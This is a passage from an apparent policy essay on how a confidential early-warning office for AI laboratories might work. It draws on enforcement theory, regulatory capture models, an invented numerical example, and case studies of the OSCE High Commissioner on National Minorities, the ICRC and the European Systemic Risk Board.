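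This exception is awkward for an early warning office, because a laboratory's refusal to act is the most natural reason to publish. Suppose a laboratory skips its safety tests and will not change its mind. If the office publishes this, a rival may skip its own tests to keep up. The office might do better to tell a government that can stop the first laboratory. If no government is willing to do so, staying quiet protects the rule only as long as the rival does not find out some other way, and it leaves the public exposed to a danger they don't know about.

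### A warning with nothing behind it

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that require no sacrifice from the sender and commit nobody to anything. The more closely the two sides' interests match, the more the listener should believe such a message. A laboratory may suspect a warning office of exaggerating, because the office's staff will look foolish if they miss a disaster but lose little by raising a false alarm.

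The office can overcome this suspicion with evidence, such as a test that the laboratory can rerun, so that the laboratory doesn't have to trust the office. A private warning should therefore work well when managers did not know about a danger and would want to fix it. It should fail when they already know and have decided that the fix costs too much.

Some theorists think that private threats carry information even when making them has no direct downside. Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a state that threatens another risks damaging their whole relationship, so a state that is not serious has a reason to hold back. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, also by Trager, summarises Anne Sartori's argument that states' threats are more credible because states protect their reputation in bargaining. An official who warns rarely and is usually right would gain credibility in the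 same way. But a good reputation only makes the warning believable, and the repair would be just as expensive.

Studies disagree about whether people find public or private threats more convincing. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63. Private Soviet statements affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public statements did, and material actions affected it most. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, a survey experiment with American citizens, found that public threats were slightly more effective than private ones at convincing people that a country would stand firm.

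The Berlin result is probably the better guide to AI laboratories, because their managers, like White House officials, hear a lot of public noise and would notice a precise private message. Still, both studies measured whether people believed a threat, and a manager can believe a warning without acting on it.

### Persuasion first, with sanctions in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) tried to combine the advantages of persuasion and punishment. They argue that most companies have mixed motives. Executives want to make money, but many also want to obey the law and think of themselves as responsible. Profit-seekers can easily exploit a regulator who only persuades, while a regulator who mostly punishes will lose the goodwill of everybody else.

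Their answer is the enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion and moves up one level each time the company refuses to cooperate. In their example, the next levels are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator becomes friendly again. Most cases should be settled by persuasion, because companies know they could eventually lose their licence if they keep refusing.

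The middle levels matter because a threat is less credible when the only sanction is drastic. A regulator that can only take a television station off the air will almost never do it, and the station's owners know this. An office that could only expose a laboratory publicly might have the same problem when the lapse is modest. It could add smaller steps, such as writing to the laboratory's board, telling a government, and then publishing only that a serious warning has gone unanswered for 60 days.

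Each step up the enforcement pyramid would need a deadline. Companies often gain by negotiating, because even a failed negotiation postpones the expense of complying, so Ayres and Braithwaite want delay itself to trigger the next step. Software security researchers already use disclosure deadlines for a similar purpose.

The pyramid may also bring in more information than persuasion or punishment alone. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, safety directors at coal mines and nursing directors at care homes would take an inspector aside, describe a problem that head office had refused to pay to fix, and point to the files that proved it. They told friendly inspectors much more than stern ones. But they also needed the inspector to have some power, because they wanted someone to force head office to spend the money.

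Ayres and Braithwaite expect persuasion to fail in two cases. Some organisations respond to neither conscience nor fines, so the regulator has to be able to shut them down. A company that cares only about profit will also cheat if it expects to deal with the regulator just once. The second case is a serious problem for AI, because a laboratory that believes it is a year away from winning a decisive race has little reason to care about its relationship with the office after that.

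The evidence that the pyramid works is also weaker than its popularity suggests. Braithwaite and his colleagues studied 96 Australian regulators and found a group, including the central bank, that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. They could not measure whether these regulators achieved more than the others.

An early warning office would occupy only the lower part of the pyramid. A regulator, prosecutor or legislature would hold the powers at the top, so laboratories would take the office as seriously as they took those bodies.

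### Why an official might choose to stay silent

The pyramid depends on an official who is willing to escalate. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model that shows why an official may prefer not to. It has a principal (such as the owner of a firm), an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent, which they can hide but cannot forge. If the evidence would cost the agent money, the agent can pay the supervisor to keep quiet, and both gain at the principal's expense. To prevent this, the principal has to pay the supervisor at least as much for revealing the evidence as the agent would pay to hide it.

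For an early warning office, the public is the principal, the laboratory is the agent and the official is the supervisor. The laboratory could reward the official's silence with a future job, early access to its models or a pleasant working relationship. Tirole's remedy is hard to copy because the science of testing AI is immature and an official who earned a bonus for each danger reported could inflate weak evidence. It may be easier to change who chooses and pays the official, since a similar change for auditors made them more truthful in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

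Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to a deal in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking for evidence. Such a deal would be especially hard to detect in an early warning office, because an official who never asks for a test result has no evidence to hide and misses no publication deadline.

Capture can happen without payment. Ayres and Braithwaite model an official who gradually comes to care about the company's interests as well as the public's. They start from a pollution example by the political scientist John Scholz, in which the regulator and the company each choose whether to cooperate. The table shows how much sulphur the regulator removes from the air each year and what the company pays.

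| | Regulator is lenient | Regulator is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they cooperated. If they meet repeatedly, they can sustain cooperation by punishing each betrayal. Capture changes these incentives by changing what the official wants.

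Suppose we score results for the public and the company from 50 (worst) to 125 (best), and the official gives some weight to the company's score and the rest to the public's. If the company evades, being tough gives both sides 75, while being lenient gives the public 50 and the company 125. Once the company's score has more than a third of the weight, the official prefers to be lenient, and the company can evade safely.

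Some sympathy for the company is useful, though. An official who cares only about the public is tempted to betray a company that has cooperated, because that raises the public's score from 100 to 125. An early warning office would be similarly tempted to publish a danger that a laboratory had already fixed, and take the credit. In Scholz's example, the official's temptation disappears at a weight of one third, the same weight that makes the official useless against a company that cheats. Other numbers would separate the two thresholds. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that professional culture can also separate them, if colleagues disapprove both of betraying honest companies and of excusing dishonest ones.

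In *The Benefits of Capture*, Reiss (2012) goes further and argues that the word "capture" is unhelpful, because it leads people to assume that close relationships between regulators and industry are bad and to overlook their benefits. She has a point, since former laboratory staff would understand the evidence best. But the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. The Australian regulators were less likely to prosecute when they oversaw few companies, dealt with a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors and hired many of them from that industry. An early warning office for AI would probably meet all four conditions. Rotating staff is the standard remedy, but few people have the expertise to take over.

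Ayres and Braithwaite's own remedy is a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group. It would see everything the regulator sees, join the negotiations and be able to take the company to court itself. In his later summary, *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite says that without a third party, regulation will be "captured and corrupted by money power".

A confidential office could not give a campaign group all its files, but it could let a few outsiders with security clearance read them. Any one of these readers could publish an overdue warning that the official had not. The readers could be captured too. Ayres and Braithwaite would guard against this by letting rival groups compete for the role, but rivals cannot easily show that a reader has done badly when the files are secret.

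### What outsiders can learn from silence

The accountability gap arises because outsiders cannot tell whether silence means that the laboratories fixed every danger or that an official buried the warnings.

A trade dispute described by Carnegie and Carson shows the difficulty. When the European Union challenged South Korea's shipbuilding practices, South Korea refused to reveal its shipbuilders' input costs, saying that disclosure would help their competitors. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting real commercial secrets or hiding evidence against itself.

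Observers learn little about whether an office has been captured by waiting to see if it publishes a warning. Suppose an observer thinks an office is equally likely to be honest or captured. An honest office would publish a warning in one year out of twenty, and a captured one never would. After a silent year, the observer should raise the probability of capture from 50% to only 51%. After ten silent years, it would be about 63%.

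Silence is more informative in many markets than it is from a confidential office. Sellers with good news reveal it, so buyers assume the worst about those who say nothing, and eventually nearly every seller has to speak. Buyers' reasoning doesn't apply to a confidential office, because even an honest official there has promised to keep quiet.

Publishing reassuring totals could make things worse. In an experiment in *When Public Signals Backfire*, people disclosed less of their private information when a related public signal was favourable, because observers then judged silence less harshly. Observers sometimes knew less than they would have without the signal. If an office announced each year that the industry looked safe, a laboratory might find it easier to say nothing about its own problems. Publishing a count of serious warnings past their deadline would carry less of this risk, provided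 that somebody other than the official checked the count.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how these arguments combine. Nobody has measured any of its numbers.

In this model, 100 insiders at AI laboratories each know of a different danger. A quarter of the dangers cost nothing to fix, and the rest cost the laboratory 30 units of money each. Being named in public over an unfixed danger costs the laboratory 100. The laboratory fixes a danger whenever fixing it costs less than the expected cost of ignoring it. Whatever the rule, a quarter of the dangers that insiders report are also free to fix.

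If the office names laboratories immediately, most insiders are too frightened to report, and only 30 do. The laboratories would rather pay 30 than 100, so they fix all 30 reported dangers.

If the office never publishes anything, 80 insiders report dangers. The laboratories face no consequences for ignoring a warning, so they fix only the quarter of reported dangers that are free to fix, or 20 of the 80.

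Under a third rule, the office warns in private, but a warning that the laboratory ignores has a 50% chance of being published. The risk of exposure deters some insiders, and 60 report. Ignoring a warning has an expected cost of 50 (half of 100), while fixing the danger costs 30, so the laboratories fix all 60 dangers and the office never has to name anyone.

If a captured official suppresses more than 40% of the publications that are due, and the laboratories know it, the expected loss from ignoring a warning falls below 30. The laboratories then fix only the 15 of the 60 dangers that are free to fix. This is the worst of the four results, even though the official may still be publishing more than half of what they should.

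The ranking depends heavily on the cost of repairs. The table's last three columns show how many dangers the laboratories fix when the cost of each costly repair is 30, 60 or 120. The captured official in the table suppresses half of the publications that are due.

| Rule | Insiders who report | Expected cost of ignoring a warning | Fixed at 30 | Fixed at 60 | Fixed at 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
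| Immediate naming | 30 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Pure privacy | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Private warning, 50% chance of publication | 60 | 50 | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| The same, with a captured official | 60 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

At a repair cost of 60, immediate naming is best, because a 50% chance of publication is no longer enough to prompt the repair. The office could raise the chance above 60%, though that might discourage more insiders from reporting. At 120, even certain exposure costs less than the repair, and pure privacy is best only because it brings in the most reports of dangers that are free to fix. This matters because the gravest dangers may be among the most expensive to fix, for example if the only safe response is to delay a flagship model while rivals release theirs.

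Private warnings with no threat of publication also work better when more dangers are free to fix. They beat immediate public naming once that share passes 37.5%, and at 75% they match private warnings backed by a threat to publish. The share would be high if laboratories mostly didn't know about their problems, and low if they already knew and had chosen to accept the risk.

How much being named would hurt a laboratory is also uncertain. When Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives whose companies had been through scandals, they found that serious financial damage was not widespread, but the executives cared deeply about their reputations. Laboratory managers might care less after repeated bad headlines. If being named did 50 units of harm instead of 100, immediate naming would still outweigh a repair cost of 30, but a 50% chance of being named, with an expected harm of 25, would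 not.

The example also assumes that a laboratory can avoid most of the damage from being named by fixing the problem afterwards. If the damage is done on the day of publication, a later fix won't reduce it, and immediate naming leads laboratories to fix only the 7 or 8 of the 30 dangers that are free to fix.

The example understates the case for naming because it assumes 100 dangers under every rule. Laboratories that expect immediate exposure may take more care beforehand. If this care prevented half of the dangers, and 30% of insiders still reported the rest, laboratories would fix 15 and leave 35, compared with 40 under the private warning with a publication threat. Naming leaves fewer dangers than the private warning if it prevents about 43 or more of the original 100.

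Finally, all the dangers in the example are equally bad. If one of the 100 could kill millions of people, the totals would matter much less than whether the insider who knows about that danger reports it and whether the laboratory will pay to fix it in time.

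## Case studies of three bodies that warn in private first

In the worked example, laboratories ignored warnings that were expensive to act on, unless they feared exposure. Three institutions have warned governments in private for long enough to show whether governments behave similarly. The OSCE High Commissioner on National Minorities, the closest model for an early warning office, warns governments about ethnic tension. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports to them on how they treat prisoners, and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warns them about threats to the financial system.

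### How the High Commissioner works

The OSCE's member states created the post of High Commissioner on National Minorities in Helsinki in July 1992, after failing to stop the wars in Yugoslavia. The High Commissioner's mandate is to provide "early warning" and, where appropriate, "early action" when tension involving a national minority could grow into a conflict that threatens peace or relations between states. Protecting minorities is mainly a means of preventing war. Farahat, in *Regulating Minority Issues through Standard-Setting and Mediation*, sees this priority in the title's use of "on" National Minorities instead of "of". The office does not investigate individual complaints.

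According to the OSCE's factsheet, High Commissioners decide where to get involved without needing approval from the country concerned or from the OSCE's decision-making bodies, which is unusual in an organisation whose 57 members normally act by consensus. They visit the country, talk to ministers and minority leaders, and gather information from almost anyone, including journalists and campaign groups. Afterwards they advise the government in confidence. After a visit, the first High Commissioner, the former Dutch foreign minister Max van der Stoel, routinely wrote to the country's foreign minister with specific recommendations, a tool that the mandate does not mention.

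Member states accepted such an intrusive official because the work would be confidential. In *Preventing Conflict Through Quiet Diplomacy* (2010), Knut Vollebaek, then High Commissioner, recalled that some states had feared having their internal problems exposed in public. Laboratories might likewise accept an intrusive AI office if it worked in confidence.

The right to visit uninvited has limits, though. The mandate excludes situations involving organised terrorism, which in 1992 ruled out Northern Ireland and the Basque Country. Under a clause quoted by Wolff (2012) in *Twenty Years On*, High Commissioners who want to move on to closer consultations about solutions may ask a committee of senior officials for authorisation. A government can also refuse to cooperate. Wolff observes that Western European countries were less willing to let the office in and harder to pressure, so it worked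 mostly in post-communist states. The AI equivalent would be an office that has access to small laboratories but not to the most powerful ones.

Member states choose the High Commissioner by consensus, so any one of them can block a candidate. The term is three years, renewable once. In 2020 the states could not agree, and the post stood empty from July to December. The office is also tiny, with roughly two dozen staff monitoring all 57 countries (Pettai 2023). Vollebaek calculated that the price of one new fighter jet, almost €90 million, would fund the office for nearly three decades, at about €3 million a year.

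If quiet efforts fail and the situation is getting out of control, the High Commissioner can issue a formal early warning to all member states. Sabanadze (2013), in *Twenty Years of Conflict Prevention*, counted only two in the office's first two decades. One concerned Macedonia in 1999 and the other Kyrgyzstan in 2010, when ethnic clashes had already begun.

Such a low number might mean that quiet diplomacy usually worked. It could equally mean that the formal warning comes too late to be much use. A High Commissioner who issues one is admitting that their own efforts have failed, which gives them a reason to delay it. An AI office could avoid this by tying its formal warnings to a deadline or a level of danger, so that issuing one would not be an admission of failure.

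### Letters that became public

Van der Stoel's diplomacy was less secret than its reputation suggests. For *The High Commissioner on National Minorities*, Cramer Marsal (2023) interviewed his successors and several former advisers. They told her that his letters to foreign ministers became public after the government had a chance to reply, and that other OSCE delegations received the correspondence. A minister could negotiate in private for a while, but knew that other governments would eventually read the advice and the answer. This is very close to a publication trigger. Later High Commissioners dropped the practice.

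Van der Stoel also used the press when he thought it would help. In 1995 Romania's parliament passed an education law that the main party of the Hungarian minority saw as an attack on Hungarian-language schooling. The party threatened civil disobedience, and the government could not soften the law without upsetting its nationalist partners. Van der Stoel asked ministers how they planned to apply it, and on 1 September he published a statement based on their assurances. The statement made it harder for the government to apply the law harshly and showed the minority that it would lose less than it had feared, and the crisis eased.

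He had used publicity without accusing anybody. An early warning office could do the same by publishing a promise a laboratory had made to it in private, such as a commitment not to run a certain kind of agent until its monitoring has improved. The laboratory would face little embarrassment at the time, but much more if it later broke the promise.

Vollebaek acknowledged that confidentiality made it hard for him to "name and shame" a government that would not cooperate and deserved condemnation. He thought this was worth accepting because other organisations were free to criticise in public. This division of labour is reasonable when journalists and campaigners can discover the problem themselves, as they usually can when a government passes a law, but they could not do so if the problem were a dangerous model that had never been released outside the laboratory.

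### Persuasion with and without the promise of membership

*International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (Kelley, 2004) provides the best test of quiet diplomacy's effect. Kelley tracked laws affecting ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania from 1991 to 1999, and interviewed 76 politicians, officials and experts. She divided this history into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government.

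In 25 of the cases, the OSCE, the EU and the Council of Europe (a separate human rights organisation) relied on persuasion, praise and criticism alone. In 19, the EU or the Council of Europe also told the country that its admission depended on changing the law. In the other 20, none of the three got involved. Kelley then judged whether the outcome met international standards and the organisations' demands.

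Countries fully met the standards in 14 of the 19 cases with membership conditions, but in only 2 of the 25 cases with persuasion alone. That is no better than the 2 of 20 cases where nobody intervened. The table splits the cases by how strongly domestic politicians opposed the change, and counts those where countries met the standards at least partly.

| Domestic opposition | No involvement | Persuasion and criticism alone | Membership conditions as well |
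|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0 of 6 | 3 of 15 | 9 of 12 |
| Moderate or weak | 4 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 7 |
| All cases | 4 of 20 | 7 of 25 | 16 of 19 |

The comparison with the 20 cases where the organisations did not intervene is biased against persuasion, because they tended to intervene where opposition was strong. But opposition was strong in similar shares of the cases where they used persuasion alone (60%) and membership conditions (63%), and membership conditions worked far better. Against strong opposition, persuasion alone never produced a law that fully met the standards.

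Persuasion did better where politicians had less to lose. After adjusting for opposition, Kelley found that persuasion also had a statistically significant effect. Her model predicts that, when opposition is weak, persuasion raises the chance of full success from 24% to 74%, though the higher figure is based on five cases or fewer. When opposition is strong, the chance is 3% with persuasion alone and 57% with conditions added. This fits the prediction that private warnings work on people who have little objection to making the change.

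Latvia's citizenship law shows the difference over time. After independence in 1991, Latvia left about 700,000 residents, mostly Russian speakers, without citizenship. Van der Stoel first offered advice in April 1993, shortly before an election, and few politicians paid attention. In June 1994 parliament passed a law with naturalisation quotas so strict that many people would have died waiting for citizenship. The Council of Europe then made clear that Latvia could not join with such a law. The prime minister asked the president to send the law back to parliament, which within weeks replaced the quotas with a more generous timetable that the European organisations had helped design.

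Estonia's case was similar. From 1992 the High Commissioner urged it to let stateless children become citizens, without success. In July 1997 the European Commission made a similar recommendation in a report on Estonia's readiness for EU membership. That December, days before EU leaders chose which countries to invite to negotiations, the government agreed to consider amendments. Parliament passed them a year later. One member of parliament told Kelley that she had changed her vote because of the link to EU membership.

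Some politicians did not take advice seriously when it came without a reward. Several people told Kelley that ministers were very polite to the High Commissioner in meetings but mocked his suggestions as soon as he left. When he warned Slovakia about a draft election law, the foreign minister replied that parliament had already passed it.

Kelley's persuasion category includes confidential letters and visits as well as press conferences and published reports meant to shame a government, so her study does not compare private warning with public naming. The category's poor results therefore count against both private advice and public criticism when no reward or penalty backs them. This implies that an early warning office may achieve little by publishing an ignored warning unless the publicity hurts the laboratory's income, recruitment or standing with a government.

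Kelley's results also leave a role for the High Commissioner. The organisations never used membership conditions without persuasion, so nobody knows how the conditions would have worked alone. The EU rarely told countries exactly what to write into their laws, and it relied on the OSCE and the Council of Europe to identify problems and report whether countries had fixed them. She concluded that membership conditions motivated governments to change and that persuasion guided the changes they made.

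### What the office achieved without the EU's help

Hughes and Sasse (2015), in *Monitoring the Monitors*, question whether the EU had so much influence. They found no close match in time between the EU's conditions and new minority laws. They also point out that candidates had only a vague target, because the EU had almost no law of its own on minorities and its members' practices differed. This is a fair challenge to Kelley's neat division between cases with conditions and cases without. But her evidence bears more directly on lawmakers' motives, because she looked at individual laws and talked to the people who voted on them, many of whom said plainly that they had acted to get into the EU.

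High Commissioners have tended to agree with her. Vollebaek often said his predecessors had an easier time because many of the governments they advised were trying to join the EU. His successor, Thors (2018), noted that the prospect of membership still encouraged reform in candidate countries. The office lacked this incentive in other countries.

It had some successes there. Kelley herself counts the improvements to Romania's education law among the few results of persuasion alone. In 2009 Slovakia adopted a language law that angered neighbouring Hungary. Vollebaek travelled between the two capitals and encouraged the governments to talk, and Slovakia eventually modified the law. Sabanadze, who worked for the office, credits him with contributing to that result. Both countries were already in the EU, so a promise of membership could not have influenced them, though both had other reasons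 to avoid a long quarrel inside it.

In Georgia the office offered help along with its advice. From 2003 it supported language teaching, local media and civil service training in regions where many Armenians and Azeris live, and the government later took over most of these activities. Vollebaek said Georgia cooperated out of self-interest, because it had already lived through ethnic conflict and did not want more. Wolff, in *The OSCE High Commissioner on National Minorities*, found that lasting change in Kyrgyzstan and Moldova depended on building local capacity.

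An AI office could copy this by lending engineers to a laboratory that lacks the skill or time to fix a problem. In the worked example, this help would make the repair cheaper, so a warning could work with a weaker threat behind it. Lending engineers would do little for a laboratory whose only safe option is to delay its best model.

Wolfgang Zellner's *Working without Sanctions*, published in ECMI's *Special Issue on the High Commissioner on National Minorities* (2014), examines how an office that cannot impose penalties can still have influence, though its subtitle calls the office's effectiveness "relative". Zellner separates slow, structural prevention, such as strengthening the rule of law, from intervention in a particular dispute. Kelley's method, which scores the laws that governments pass, can miss useful work of both kinds. In 1998, for example, the Hungarian party threatened to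 leave Romania's government. Van der Stoel talked to the president and promoted a plan for a university teaching in Hungarian and German. Nobody built the university, but the plan gave the party's moderates something to show their supporters, and the party stayed in government until the end of its term.

The other explanation for the office's influence is the person who holds it. Lamberto Zannier, a former High Commissioner, told Cramer Marsal that "the institution is in fact the person". Prestige and old contacts helped High Commissioners gain access. Rolf Ekéus, for instance, was able to start a dialogue with Turkey on minorities because he had worked with the Turkish military while overseeing Iraq's disarmament for the UN. He said no other High Commissioner had started such a dialogue.

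Most High Commissioners also took the job late in long careers, and a former adviser said they did not need it to win their next post. This helps protect against the kind of capture Tirole described. An AI office could appoint someone who does not want to work for a laboratory again, although such people may be rare in a young industry.

It is much less clear that personality changed what governments did. Cramer Marsal did not examine particular interventions, and the office-holders she interviewed were partly assessing themselves. Van der Stoel had the greatest reputation, but he also served when the EU's offer was most attractive, and he was the one who published his letters. We cannot tell from his record which of the three mattered most. His reputation also did not stop Latvia's president from dismissing his criticism of the country's language law by saying that "Van der Stoel is not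 Europe, he is only one voice".

### Judging crises that never happened

Vollebaek described conflict prevention as a business in which no news is good news, which makes it very hard to evaluate. Estonia and Latvia did not go to war in the 1990s, and van der Stoel worked hard in both countries. But they might have stayed peaceful without him, because their leaders wanted to join the EU and had strong reasons to avoid a fight with Russia. Failures are easier to document, and official inquiries have done so for the United Nations and the World Health Organization.

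Confidentiality makes the problem worse, because the people who know what happened usually have a stake in the answer. Ghebali assessed the office at its own request in *The High Commissioner on National Minorities after 15 Years*. Kemp produced *Quiet Diplomacy in Action* in cooperation with the office, and noted that confidentiality had kept people from writing much about it. He later praised its "track record" of conflict prevention in *Politics and National Minorities* (2013), speaking as a former adviser at its anniversary. Both may well be right, and they know details that no outsider could. But their overall verdicts deserve less weight than Kelley's, because she had no connection to the office and included cases where it failed.

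Before each warning, an AI office could write down what it expected to happen if the laboratory did nothing and whether the laboratory was already planning a fix. This would leave better evidence than the High Commissioner has left. An outside auditor could hold these notes and check them years later. The notes would stop the office from inventing successes afterwards, though they would not prove that a disaster would have happened without the warning.

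### The Red Cross's conditions for speaking out

The ICRC, a private organisation, visits people detained by governments and armed groups in conflicts. The Geneva Conventions give it the right to visit prisoners of war and civilian internees in wars between states, but elsewhere it needs permission. Its delegates talk to prisoners without guards in the room, return to check on them, and report in confidence to the detaining authorities. Those authorities let it in partly because they trust it not to tell the press.

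This confidentiality has a written limit. In a doctrine that it published in 2005, the ICRC reserved the right to condemn a government or armed group publicly if four conditions all hold:

- The violations are major and are repeated or likely to be repeated.
- Its delegates have seen the violations themselves, or reliable and verifiable sources have established them.
- Confidential efforts have failed to stop the violations.
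- Publicity would be in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

Before it condemns an authority, the ICRC can take two milder steps. It can quietly ask other governments to use their influence, and it can announce that its confidential dialogue with the authority is not working, without saying what it found. An AI office could make the same kind of announcement about a laboratory that stops answering.

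The doctrine has no deadline, and the ICRC decides for itself whether each condition holds. The last condition gives it the most room to stay silent. A government that feels betrayed may shut the delegates out, and prisoners usually suffer when that happens, so the ICRC can nearly always argue for waiting. In June 2007 it did publicly condemn Myanmar's military government for abuses that included forcing prisoners to carry supplies for the army. But the government had been obstructing the ICRC's prison visits since late 2005, so the ICRC had little access left to lose.

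An early warning office that relied on a laboratory's goodwill for access to its models would have the same reason to keep delaying a public warning. A legal right of access would help, because the laboratory could not then lock the office out for publishing.

### The confidential reports on Iraq

Outsiders can judge the ICRC's work in Iraq unusually well because its report leaked. Between March and October 2003, its delegates made 29 visits to 14 places where the American-led coalition held prisoners. In May they gave the coalition a memorandum based on more than 200 allegations of ill-treatment. In July they sent another paper with about 50 allegations from the military intelligence section of Camp Cropper, near Baghdad's airport. Shortly afterwards the coalition closed that section, and the ICRC saw the ill-treatment of those prisoners decline sharply and even stop. This looks like a success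 for private warning, although the coalition may have had other reasons for closing the section.

At Abu Ghraib prison the result was different. In mid-October ICRC delegates found that guards were keeping prisoners naked in bare concrete cells, in total darkness, for days at a time. They broke off the visit and demanded an explanation, and a military intelligence officer told them it was "part of the process". Soldiers went on abusing prisoners for weeks and took photographs of it. In January 2004 an American soldier, Joseph Darby, gave a disc of the photographs to army investigators, who opened a criminal inquiry. The ICRC delivered its full report to the coalition in February. CBS broadcast some of the photographs in late April, and the *Wall Street Journal* published the report on 7 May.

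The ICRC's warning was early, specific and correct, and it went to people who could have stopped the abuse. It failed because those people already knew about the treatment and regarded at least some of it as policy. If an executive had already accepted a risk, an AI warning office would need a quick way to take its warning to the board or a government.

The case only partly supports publicity, though. Darby went to investigators, not the press, and the army started its criminal inquiry more than three months before the public saw the photographs. His evidence was harder to explain away than a delegate's account, and he gave it to people with the power to prosecute. Publicity later turned the internal investigation into a political crisis.

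The ICRC defended its silence by saying that it needed to keep visiting prisoners and that the coalition had acted on some of its recommendations. What happened at Camp Cropper partly supports this argument. But it is uncomfortable that the public learned about both the success and the failure only because somebody broke the ICRC's promise of confidentiality.

### The European Systemic Risk Board

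The EU set up the ESRB in 2010 to watch for dangers to the whole financial system, after supervisors who focused on individual banks had missed them. It can issue warnings, or recommendations that also propose a remedy and a timetable, to EU institutions, member states or financial supervisors, but it cannot order them to act.

The board's founding regulation makes it easier to warn privately than publicly. The board can adopt a warning by a simple majority, but it needs two thirds of the votes cast to publish one. It must also tell the Council, which represents the member states' governments, early enough for them to react. Governors of national central banks hold most of the votes, so many of those deciding whether to embarrass a country know that their own could later face a public warning. Executives of AI laboratories on a similar board would have the same reason to keep warnings private.

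The regulation's best idea is the duty to "act or explain". Anyone who receives a recommendation must report what they have done about it or justify doing nothing. If the board finds the justification inadequate, it informs the recipient and the Council in confidence. But a government that receives a warning without a recommendation need not answer, which is a problem when nobody yet knows how to fix the danger. An AI office should ask for a reasoned reply to every serious warning, even if it cannot propose a remedy.

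The ESRB grades compliance with its recommendations on a five-step scale from fully compliant to non-compliant, and separately grades authorities' explanations for not complying. This gives outsiders more information than the High Commissioner or the ICRC provides. But the scores measure whether authorities adopted the measures the ESRB wanted, not whether the financial system became safer.

Its housing warnings are a rougher test. In September 2016 the board adopted warnings to eight countries (Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom) about housing-market risks, and published them two months later. In 2019 it judged that all of them except Austria and the United Kingdom still had not done enough, and sent those six recommendations. Austria received one in 2021.

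Some of these countries did act in the meantime. Sweden, for instance, made heavily indebted households repay their mortgages faster from 2018. But limiting mortgages is unpopular, and public warnings alone did not persuade most of the governments to go as far as the board wanted. This agrees with Kelley's finding that criticism achieves little when the change is politically difficult.

The German case shows how a private interval can help. The board adopted a recommendation on German housing on 2 December 2021 and published it in February 2022. In January 2022, Germany's financial regulator announced that banks would have to hold extra capital against mortgages. German officials had already been considering such steps, so the recommendation may not have caused the decision. But the delay let them present the measures as their own, which is the face-saving that Kurizaki's model predicts.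 Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because there is no public count of the warnings that the board has kept private.

### What an AI office could take from each

| | High Commissioner | ICRC | ESRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | 57 states, by consensus | An assembly of Swiss citizens that chooses its own members | Mostly central bank governors, who sit because of their jobs |
| Access | Chooses where to go, but governments can refuse to cooperate | A legal right in wars between states, permission elsewhere | Data from central banks and supervisors |
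| Leverage | Little of its own, and most when the EU backed it | The possibility of public condemnation | A duty to act or explain, for recommendations only |
| Publication | Mostly at the High Commissioner's discretion, with formal warnings to member states | Four written conditions, which the ICRC judges itself | A two-thirds vote |

Of the three bodies, the ICRC best protects its leaders from the governments they may have to criticise, because no government can veto their appointment or refuse to renew their terms. But outsiders can't easily remove them either. An AI office could get much of this independence if a legislature appointed its head for a long, non-renewable term and laboratories had no vote.

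None of the three has a good rule for publishing its warnings. The High Commissioner and the ICRC can always find a reason to wait, while the ESRB leaves the choice to a committee whose members could themselves receive warnings. Van der Stoel's practice of releasing his letters after the government had replied was better. An AI office that copied him would have to add a deadline for replies, because otherwise a laboratory could keep a warning private by never replying.

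The record also suggests that confidentiality helps a body gain access but does little to make others follow its advice. For that, the High Commissioner relied on the EU's influence. Laboratories want things from governments, including public contracts and permits for data centres, so an office could draw on some of the governments' influence if officials had to read its assessment before granting them.

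A warning body that relies on rewards offered by other institutions loses influence once those rewards are granted. Romania promised the Council of Europe that it would pass a law on minorities, joined in 1993, and never passed the law. Latvia resisted further advice on citizenship for several years after the Council admitted it, until the EU made its own membership offer depend on following that advice. A laboratory that needed only one permit could ignore the office after receiving it, so the office's assessment would have to count again each time the laboratory trained or released a more capable model.

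## Official inquiries into warnings that stayed private

Outsiders can rarely read a High Commissioner's letters or the ICRC's reports. After a disaster, though, an institution sometimes opens its files to investigators, who can then see who received a warning, when they received it, and how they replied. Five such inquiries concern warnings that officials first handled in private. Three examined the United Nations' conduct in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Myanmar. The other two examined the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and the collapse of an American bank.

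The private warnings in these cases failed in four ways. Some never reached the people who could act. Others did, but the recipients either did not believe them or believed them and did nothing. Officials sometimes softened a warning before passing it on because they feared losing access to the government concerned.

These inquiries are much better evidence of how a warning gets lost than of how often private warnings fail. They draw on cables, minutes and emails as well as people's memories. But they cannot show the failure rate, because panels are appointed after disasters and so miss the private warnings that worked. If an office gave 100 private warnings and 95 of them worked, investigators would probably examine only some of the other five. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes it easy to pick out the one cable that mattered from thousands that did not.

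### The cable from Kigali

In January 1994 a small UN force was monitoring a peace agreement between Rwanda's government and a rebel movement. Its commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, cabled UN headquarters in New York about an informant who trained the Interahamwe, a pro-government militia. The cable was dated 11 January but arrived on the evening of 10 January, New York time (National Security Archive, 2014).

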